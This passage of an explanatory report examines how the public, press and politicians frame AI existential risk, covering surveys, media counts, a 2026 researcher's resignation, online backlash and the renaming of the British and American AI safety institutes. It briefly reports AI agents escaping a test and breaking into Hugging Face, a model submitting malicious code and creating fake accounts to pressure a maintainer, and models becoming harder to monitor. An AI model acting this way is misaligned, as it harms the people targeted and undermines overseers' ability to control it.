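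Only one result, the −0.42, fits the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where the p-value implies that the data are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Reading briefly about extinction once therefore reduces people's concern about present harms very little, if at all.

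People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms could include human extinction. Many people may not have taken the extinction scenarios literally, or they may have scored both kinds of harm so high that the scale left little room to separate them. Either way, these ratings are a crude measure of how people weigh the two.

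### Five headlines and years of news

Survey respondents can rate two dangers eight out of ten each without having to choose between them, so ratings are a poor test of what happens when attention is limited. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI, both of which come closer to a real choice. But in their article, they judge the distraction argument only by the ratings.

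Their control group read nothing. In a newspaper, an article about extinction may take the place of one about biased hiring software. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing can't show what effect the missing article would have had.

Drawing conclusions about years of coverage is even harder. The participants answered soon after reading, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted a week. Repetition might make them larger, or people might get bored and stop paying attention. By February 2024, everyone in the study had also lived through a year of open letters and alarming interviews. If that coverage had changed what people worried about, it would have changed the control group too, so comparing the groups would not reveal it.

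Hoes put the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, similarly says that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

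Longer exposure can apparently change views more, at least among people who choose it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if nobody impeded its development, rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. People who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more, as one would expect if they were learning. But the survey had no comparison group, and an audience that starts at 50 percent is not typical of the public. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

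### Which warnings people find persuasive

Campaigners have also tested messages about AI, usually to find out which ones would help them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examines whether talking about human extinction is a good way to get the public to demand rules on AI. The team, from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, believe that AI could cause extinction and want rules that would make this less likely.

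In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a survey comparing 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so a typical person saw every message three or four times. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale they can call everything important.

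Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups of respondents, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The ranking shows only how the messages compared with one another. A message can come last among persuasive ones and still persuade people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme, and one unpopular message can sharply lower the average. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best about as often as worst. Respondents also only said what would move them to sign a petition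 or contact a politician, which is easier than doing either.

Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls that asked about each worry separately. Around 60 percent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, 57 percent about its effect on jobs, and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. These figures are almost the same, yet people rank loss of control much lower when they have to choose. This is a good reason to be careful with Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, which might also have missed a change in people's priorities. But the low ranking also counts against the distraction argument. If people who have to choose still put extinction last after several years of publicity, it can't have pushed other worries very far out of most people's minds.

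The authors have a stake in the result, since it supports their recommended strategy of campaigning on jobs and children. But they say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so the finding goes against the message that worked on them.

They attribute the weak result for extinction partly to people having no experience of anything like it. By the following summer, campaigners could point to a real event, the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, held just before and after the full details came out. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part.

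The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The August script described the Hugging Face break-in instead, and Engagious reports that it had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Possible future disasters that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

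This fits the idea that events sway the public more than warnings do, but the evidence is thin. The summary omits the scores and the number of participants. The August script also differed in other ways. For example, it included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is "dehumanizing", which scored much better. Engagious doesn't name who paid for the research, but the client's aims are fairly clear because the summary recommends a story "in support of safety guardrails" and calls the opposing arguments weak.

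Two findings bear more directly on labels. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of particular rules, such as a "kill switch" for use in a crisis or a duty to report dangerous incidents. Those rules are regulation, so the general word seems to have put people off measures they would accept individually. It may also have made them think of other rules they would dislike, in which case they were responding to more than the word. In the first round, people supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A label that made such a catastrophe seem silly might therefore reduce support for those policies less than campaigners fear.

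### The metaphors people choose for themselves

A label can directly affect only people who come across it, and asking people to describe AI in their own words is one way to find out whether they have. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" with the best metaphor for how it works (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). Software then sorted the 11,790 usable answers into clusters of similar meaning, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 main metaphors.

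| Metaphor | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Tool | 10% |
| Brain | 10% |
| Search engine | 9% |
| Assistant | 8% |
| Robot | 8% |
| Computer | 7% |
| Mirror or mimic | 4% |
| Child | 4% |
| Animal | 2% |
| God | 1% |
| Thief | 0.5% |

None of the 20 is a parrot or autocomplete, but the examples that Cheng and colleagues publish include a few traces of both ideas. One person wrote that AI learns patterns and can "parrot back information". Another wrote that humans and AI are "just different breeds of parrots", which is close to the joke Sam Altman made in 2022. A third called AI a computer predicting the next word with "no understanding". These people may have picked up the ideas from experts or thought of them independently, since "to parrot" is an ordinary English verb.

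The parrot's absence doesn't prove that nobody mentioned one. The researchers put the published parrot remarks in the animal group, and others could be in the mirror group or among the roughly 1,200 answers that fit no group. But the whole animal group made up only 2 percent of the answers. The data are public, so an exact count is possible. The survey ended in August 2024, and the phrase may have spread since.

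People drew on films and folklore more readily than on the experts' vocabulary. Some mentioned the Terminator. One person reached a conclusion similar to the doomers' by comparing AI to the golem, a creature from centuries-old Jewish legend that "will inevitably turn on its creator".

Public opinion was also moving away from the image of AI as a parrot. The American Dialect Society honoured "stochastic parrot" while the survey was running, yet the share of metaphors that likened AI to a person rose by 34 percent over the same months. People increasingly compared it to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to score how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI sound. Warmth rose by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent. Critics may have contributed to the fall in competence, but it could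 equally have come from people using chatbots and catching their mistakes.

There is some evidence that a metaphor can change people's opinions once they adopt it. In experiments that Cheng and colleagues cite, people who read about crime as a "virus" infecting a city were more likely to favour rehabilitation than those who read about it as a "beast". For AI, the survey shows only a correlation between metaphors and opinions, and it is weak. Age, sex, race, the date of the survey and how often people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in how much they trusted it. Adding the metaphor they chose raised this to 15 percent. Other things being equal, people who called AI a thief trusted it least, but they may have chosen that word because they already distrusted it.

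## How have the press and political groups used the labels?

People who don't follow the AI debate probably first meet its labels in the news or on social media. In April 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt complained in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* that the mass media were making "AI Doomerism" mainstream. She pointed to a New York Times essay headlined "If we don't master AI, it will master us" and to a Time article in which Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes on rogue data centres.

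Weiss-Blatt also defined an AI doomer as someone who makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, has no evidence for them, has consumed too much science fiction, and wants frightened people's support and money. Her definition settles the argument in advance, because anyone who has evidence isn't a doomer. Gary Marcus had just asked online whether he counted as one, since he doubted that robots would take over but feared that misinformation would undermine democracy. Weiss-Blatt decided he didn't, because a doomer had to meet every criterion.

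### How much of the news is about catastrophe?

Researchers can check the complaint about the press by sorting a large number of articles into categories and counting them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the 16,312 that reported harms or risks, summarised each harm, and sorted the summaries into categories that two of the researchers had worked out by labelling 1,060 of them by hand.

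| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abusive images, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

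An article could count in more than one row. About one in fourteen articles on AI's harms mentioned an existential risk. Those that did made up under 3 percent of all the AI articles collected.

GPT-4o made many mistakes in the sorting, but they may partly cancel out in the totals. If it found 70 percent of the real cases in a category, and 65 percent of the cases it flagged were right, it would flag about 108 cases for every 100 real ones. That would be close to the true total, even though many of the individual labels would be wrong. The sample is a bigger problem. Allaham and his co-authors could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so they missed much of what subscribers read.

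Other counts also suggest that doom is a small part of AI news. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic story. CARMA, a media-monitoring company, analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. According to Marketing-Interactive, a trade publication, 57 percent of that coverage was optimistic.

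Weiss-Blatt could still be right about the most prominent articles. People may argue for months about one essay on extinction in The New York Times and forget a hundred reports on chatbots in banking. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, a study of three leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, found that they kept presenting AI as inevitable while leaving open how it would turn out. It found neither simple hype nor simple panic.

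Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that stories about extinction distract readers from present harms, and these counts indicate that most newspaper coverage of AI risk was still about present harms. But nobody knows what the newspapers would have published in place of the extinction stories.

Most of this research measures which dangers journalists write about, not how often they use labels such as "doomer". But the researchers' own categories can contain such labels. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) lists an "existential risk narrative" and a "real, immediate societal risks narrative" among those that Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues identified in the debate. The word "real" in the second name could easily lead a reader to conclude that existential risk isn't real.

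### Why a raw count misleads

A newspaper might publish 200 articles about AI one year, 20 of which mention extinction, and 2,000 the next year, 120 of which mention it. A critic could accurately report that the paper mentions extinction six times as often, but the share of articles that mention it has fallen from 10 percent to 6 percent, so the paper's AI coverage has become less focused on extinction. Judging whether journalists have become more alarmist requires the share, though the raw count does show how often a regular reader comes across the idea.

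A 2023 University of Nottingham blog post reported over 2,000 English-language news items on AI and existential risk since 2005, with a sharp rise from about 2017. AI coverage overall was also growing fast, so the rise alone doesn't show that the coverage had become gloomier.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) provide a better measure in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They searched for words that evoke danger in articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The share of articles containing at least one such word rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Coverage became more concerned with danger, though the method is crude, since even the word "safe" can count. They also noticed more references to unspecified "AI risks", which readers could take to mean either bias or extinction.

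A newspaper's share of negative AI stories should be compared with its other coverage, because some newspapers are negative about most subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to identify the moral of 8,924 AI stories from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories were much more likely to teach caution than those from the other regions. The models rated 33 percent of North American AI stories as negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other three regions. But the North American outlets were even more negative about other subjects, with 41 percent of a sample of their other stories rated negative.

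When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. This adjustment is probably too large, because they used the same models to rate both the mood and the moral of each story, and a story may seem negative because it warns about AI. It is safer to conclude that American and Canadian outlets give their readers a good deal of bad news about AI, and even more about everything else.

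### From "woke" machines to "woke" researchers

Left-wing and right-wing outlets in the United States both reported on discrimination by AI, but they focused on different victims. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the harms in 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36 percent of the articles from right-wing outlets and 25 percent of those from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down black applicants, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

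Right-wing outlets accused the government of trying to "make AI woke". The researchers quote such phrases as examples of politicised language, but GPT-4o paraphrased the articles before the analysis, so the journalists may have used different words.

When covering AI safety failures, left-wing outlets tended to write about weak guardrails, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind. Similarly, in the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of right-wing articles about AI's harms and 6.8 percent of left-wing ones. Some of those articles may have mocked the idea. Still, up to late 2024, extinction was not a particularly left-wing subject in the press, and people used the word "woke" to attack chatbots. By September 2026, people were using it against researchers who warned about extinction.

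### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), a long essay on the subculture behind such warnings, quotes the post. Huxiu's Chinese translation of the essay, *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), has Coxon predicting extinction by the end of the century (本世纪末), about seventy years later than the date in his post.

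The post had over 100 million views within days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post about the company neglecting safety had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", had about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, an article for Fortune, compares the three and asks what had changed. (Views are not people, since someone who sees a post twice counts twice.)

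Lichtenberg's main answer is that people were already angry about data centres. Polls show American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them so fast was bad, and 77 percent were worried about electricity prices. People who already distrusted AI companies would presumably be more willing to believe an employee who said the companies were gambling with their lives.

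The timing fits, but the three posts are a poor test. Sharma wrote just as opinion was turning, yet reached far fewer people than Leike had two years earlier, when hardly anyone was protesting about data centres. The posts also differed in content, although Lichtenberg calls Leike's "nearly identical" to Coxon's. In the quoted sentence, Leike complained about management, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", whereas Coxon wrote that everyone might die and gave a date.

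Earlier incidents are another possible explanation. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July, and over 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed a letter asking for help in slowing development. Journalists and politicians knew about these events. But most people in Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard of the escape, so it can't have prepared many ordinary readers for Coxon's post unless the news spread widely in the following weeks.

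Within hours, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger confirmed that people at the company believed this, and two other safety researchers there backed Coxon's account. Coxon's own job had been to make models more powerful, and he left two months before he would have received his shares. He seemed to be speaking against his own interests, which made him look like what Bristow and colleagues call a surprising validator.

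Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, disputes that picture in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He accepts that Coxon was sincere but describes him as a "long-time AGI doomer" who belonged to the effective altruist network before he worked at either company and had its help in publicising his resignation. If so, readers had less reason to be surprised by his opinion. But holding an opinion for a long time doesn't make it wrong, and Hubinger's estimate doesn't depend on when Coxon formed his. Help from friends doesn't easily explain the difference in views either, since Leike and Sharma presumably also had friends who worried about AI.

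### What is an availability cascade?

Lichtenberg also gives a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. When someone voices a fear, others remember it more easily and find it more plausible, so some of them repeat it, and the belief spreads without anyone learning anything new about the danger.

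A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so neither Coxon's audience nor a cascade, if there was one, is evidence of whether he was right.

Johnston, an advocate who studied the backlash against the warnings, describes the same weeks as a "preference cascade", in which people start to admit a view they already held when they see others doing so. This would reverse the silencing effect of labels, as people who had kept quiet for fear of being called doomers found that others shared their view.

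Cascades of this kind can depend on very small differences. Suppose 100 people privately worry about AI. The first will say so whatever happens, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on. The first person speaks, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 have spoken. Now suppose that the second person waits for two others instead of one. The first person speaks and nobody follows. The two groups have almost the same opinions, but one looks like a mass movement and the other like a lone eccentric. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain riots.)

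Some evidence supports the idea that people already held the view. The polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cited in 2025 had already found that most people were concerned about losing control of AI. According to Johnston, the firm Blue Rose Research found that the salience of AI to the public rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds, so it can rise without anyone becoming more worried.

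Both kinds of cascade are easy to see afterwards but hard to predict, which limits their use as explanations. Any post can look like the start of a cascade or like one that narrowly failed, depending on how widely it spread. If concern faded as soon as newspapers stopped covering the issue, that would suggest repetition had caused most of it.

### Ten thousand hostile posts

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI, then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and connecting AI safety to the "woke left". Others were criticism of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the argument that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, but they became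 much more common just after Coxon resigned.

Much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the AI industry or the government. They included Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups linked to the industry, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. They also included the White House, which reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". But some of the busiest accounts had no known connection to the industry, and a few belonged to people on the left who think fears about safety are hype.

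Johnston (2026) had already described a similar campaign in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, in which over a dozen conservative influencers published suspiciously similar posts opposing a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. Similar wording is fairly good evidence of coordination, because people who share an opinion don't usually express it in the same words. The September study relies more on who posted and when, but people who dislike AI regulation would have had a reason to post in the week after Coxon's resignation even if nobody had organised them.

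Johnston also chose the accounts because they were spreading the attacks. The study can show that accounts with industry ties were prominent among them, but not what share of all the hostility towards AI safety came from the industry. Thousands of people with small followings may have been posting the same things unprompted. A search for people promoting Coxon's side would probably also find connected organisations, and Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise AI risk.

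The rise after September 8, like the raw count of newspaper articles, doesn't account for growth in the overall discussion of AI. People were posting more about AI that week, so attacks on safety researchers would have increased even if they had stayed a constant share of the conversation. AI tools can also mistake a joke or a hostile quotation for an attack. Johnston has a stake in the result, as an advocate on the side these accounts were attacking.

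The study's categories mix labels, such as "doomer cult," with arguments, such as the claim that liability law is enough. Measuring how much of the backlash was name-calling would require counting the two separately.

Johnston thinks the campaign is working and cites the White House's participation as a sign. But the White House is on the list of accounts that drove the campaign, so its posts are weak evidence that the campaign persuaded it.

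### A plot or a sales pitch?

Critics on the right tended to call the warnings a plot. In the posts Johnston collected, they variously blamed left-wingers, globalists, or OpenAI and Anthropic, which they said were trying to entrench their power. Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, called the Coxon episode a psy-op, meaning psychological warfare. Within about a week, he had joined Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in calling for slower development.

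Critics on the left more often called the warnings a sales pitch. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) asks whether the executives were promoting their products to attract investment. Whatever they believed, Lennard writes, talk of extinction let them avoid discussing the harm AI already does, at a time when people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres. In a Jacobin essay on doomsaying, Richard Seymour argued that the warnings were a sales pitch. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic warnings a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation.

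Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, named this kind of criticism "criti-hype" in 2021. It accepts a company's claims about how powerful its product is and turns them into a warning. Weiss-Blatt borrows an example from the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who wrote about Facebook when people feared that political adverts there could swing elections. That fear helped Facebook, because advertisers would want to buy space on a platform that can persuade anyone of anything. Similarly, someone who warns that a chatbot may soon outwit humanity is also telling investors that it's extraordinarily clever.

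The idea helps show who gains from a warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. A company that sells rat poison may boast about how deadly it is, and the boast may be true.

It's also unclear whether AI companies gained. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell in the days after the warnings. Coxon gave up his own shares, which would be odd if he were acting as a salesman. CARMA's analysis of articles from 2025, before the warnings, suggests that Anthropic's reputation for caution had not earned it much better coverage than its rivals. The company received 4 percent of the coverage of AI companies, against OpenAI's 22 percent. The companies might still benefit in the long run if they help write the rules, though that benefit would be harder to measure than a change in share price.

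In the Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by persuading everyone that its engineers are geniuses who know best. Ball observes that few journalists asked why a junior researcher's opinion about extinction should carry such weight. That is a good question about Coxon, whose job was training models, not forecasting. Ball adds that the real counter-argument is about the framing, not the probabilities. But if Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is about right, changing the framing won't make anyone safer.

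The charge of hype has some academic support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to back them up. They searched two databases of academic journals and left out the blogs and books where much of the debate takes place, so they may have missed the strongest arguments as well as the weakest. Their account of the politics is less reliable. They credit the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, but by September 2026 Andreessen's firm was among those attacking people who warn about it.

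### Who was on whose side?

For a few days, politicians on the left and right shared the alarm. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was working on a bill to pause AI development. More than twenty members of Congress called for action.

| Group | What they said about the warnings | What they wanted |
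| --- | --- | --- |
| Cruz, Sanders and other politicians | The danger is real | Action, though not all the same action |
| Heads of OpenAI and Anthropic | The danger is real | A slowdown that everyone joins |
| Political groups tied to the industry | Effective altruists are behind them | Little new regulation |
| Lennard, Seymour and others on the left | They are hype or a distraction | Action on the harm AI does now |
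| Duncan and Greenwood | The wrong people are giving them | Independent experts and outside checks |
| Williams and other "humanists" | The danger is real | An end to the race, led by someone other than effective altruists |

Some of the harshest critics of safety researchers want more regulation. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a world in which governments ignore the risk of drones hitting airliners and pay bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Greenwood mocks the bloggers but wants the experienced aviation experts back. According to Huxiu's summary, Duncan's essay ends with a call for compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication and outside supervision. Many safety researchers ask for roughly the same measures.

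The people who fear AI are also divided. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to machines, and that "humanists" should take over. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* complains that attacks on billionaire executives excite many people, while careful demands, such as a pause conditional on everyone else pausing, don't. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* describes people who don't much care whether AI works and think the rich are forcing it on everyone else.

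"Effective altruist" had therefore become an insult with opposite meanings. The posts Johnston collected portray effective altruists as fanatics who want to stifle the AI industry, but Williams considers them too friendly with the industry to stop it. Duncan accuses the overlapping rationalist community of fostering "race science" and an affection for autocracy, while others call the same people woke. Someone told only that effective altruists are behind a proposal can tell that the speaker dislikes it, but not why.

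### Did the labels divide people?

Most of these divisions are older than September 2026. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed AI professionals. They found that whether to slow AI down or speed it up was already one of three main debates. On Twitter, the words closest to the topic of existential risk were ordinary ones such as "destroy" and "take over", not names for people. They published only the five closest words for each topic, so "doomer" may have ranked lower.

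The industry was also already quarrelling with safety groups. In October 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, had accused some of those groups of serving themselves or hidden billionaires. Levine, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such opposition was always latent, because companies have money at stake and many people in the industry dislike any regulation. On this view, the safety movement's efforts to gain influence gave its opponents a reason to organise, but didn't create them. That seems right, because Andreessen Horowitz would have had the same investments to protect without the label "doomer".

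The left's objections go back at least to the open letters of 2023, and Williams objects to what effective altruists do, so renaming them wouldn't help.

"Woke" is the most likely exception. It made fear of extinction sound like a left-wing cause, although the press hadn't treated it as one from 2022 to 2024, and Ted Cruz didn't either. If the label had an effect of its own, conservatives who saw it should have lost interest in AI safety faster than conservatives who didn't. Johnston's collection can't be used to test this, because it records what people posted and not what their readers came to think.

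## Have the labels changed policy and funding?

It is easier to find out whether a new name changed a government office than whether it changed a reader's mind, because governments date their decisions and publish most of their budgets. When an office's name and work both change, the new name may have changed the work, for example because staff dropped topics that no longer seemed to fit. But the work may have changed before the name did, or new leaders may have changed both. The order of events often shows which explanation is most likely.

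### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Each institute was supposed to test new models for dangerous abilities. By June 2025 both governments had removed the word "safety" from their institute's name.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at a security conference in Munich. The government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, attributes the new name to a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the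 Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its original goal was broader. According to eWeek, it set out in 2023 to explore "all the risks", including social harms.

Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start, which would mean that the new name described what it was already doing. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He also kept loss of control within the institute's remit, though he didn't use the phrase. He wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing AI.

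The institute's later work supports him on that point. In July 2025 it and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published that December, reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. All of this work would have suited an AI Safety Institute. The clearest change in remit was the exclusion of bias, but Kyle announced that along with the new name, so the name can't have caused it.

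The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using AI in defence.

It isn't obvious why Kyle wanted a new name if the work was staying much the same. He said that it matched what the public expected of such a body. The timing suggests he may also have been responding to the change of government in Washington. Three days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, the new American vice president, JD Vance, had told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's declaration. The change of government in London explains the timing less well, because Labour had been in power since July 2024 and had kept the old name for seven months. But nothing Kyle published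 connects the new name with Vance.

### What happened to the American institute

The Trump administration changed the US AI Safety Institute's instructions to its partners before it changed the institute's name. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In March, Will Knight reported in Wired that the institute's outside partners had received a new cooperation agreement. The old agreement had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills the institute wanted from them. The new one omitted all three and asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

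The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, on June 3, 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. It would also defend American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The department's list of tasks mentions covert, malicious behaviour by AI only in systems made by America's adversaries, but thirteen months later agents from OpenAI, an American company, escaped from a test.

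People disagreed at the time about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's article for an advocacy group, described the centre as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". Carvao also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since he promised both to uphold security standards and to stop them from limiting innovators.

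On this evidence, a change of government changed both the institute's name and its work. The word "safety" may still have done some damage. Lutnick complained about censorship rather than predictions of extinction, which suggests that he associated "safety" with rules on what chatbots may say. This looks like the politicisation that some people in the industry had feared. People who fear extinction complain that "safety" is now toxic in Washington, though they find that many officials will listen once someone explains the arguments. Some Republicans were already avoiding the word before Trump returned to office. In September 2024, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, had a bill before the House science committee to put the institute into law as a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability".

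The renaming barely affected the budget. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024 and the same amount for the centre in fiscal 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for another of Obernolte's bills, which would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right amount. The bill would also change "Standards" to "Security" in the centre's name, keeping its initials the same.

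The centre has had more trouble keeping a director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a director who lost the job within days of getting it in April. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. By November, the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, and the centre had its third name.

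| | British institute | American institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped "safety" | February 14, 2025 | June 3, 2025 |
| Name in November 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Reason officials gave | To reflect a focus on serious risks to security | To stop censorship and regulation from limiting innovators |
| Yearly budget in 2026 | About $80 million | $10 million |
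| Public research in late 2026 | Still publishing, including on loss of control | Stopped by August |

The American centre stopped publishing more than a year after the word "safety" was removed from its name. In between, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the new name evidently didn't prevent it from publishing. The British institute's name also lost the word, and it kept publishing. Money, leadership and independence from politicians are more plausible reasons for the difference than the name change.

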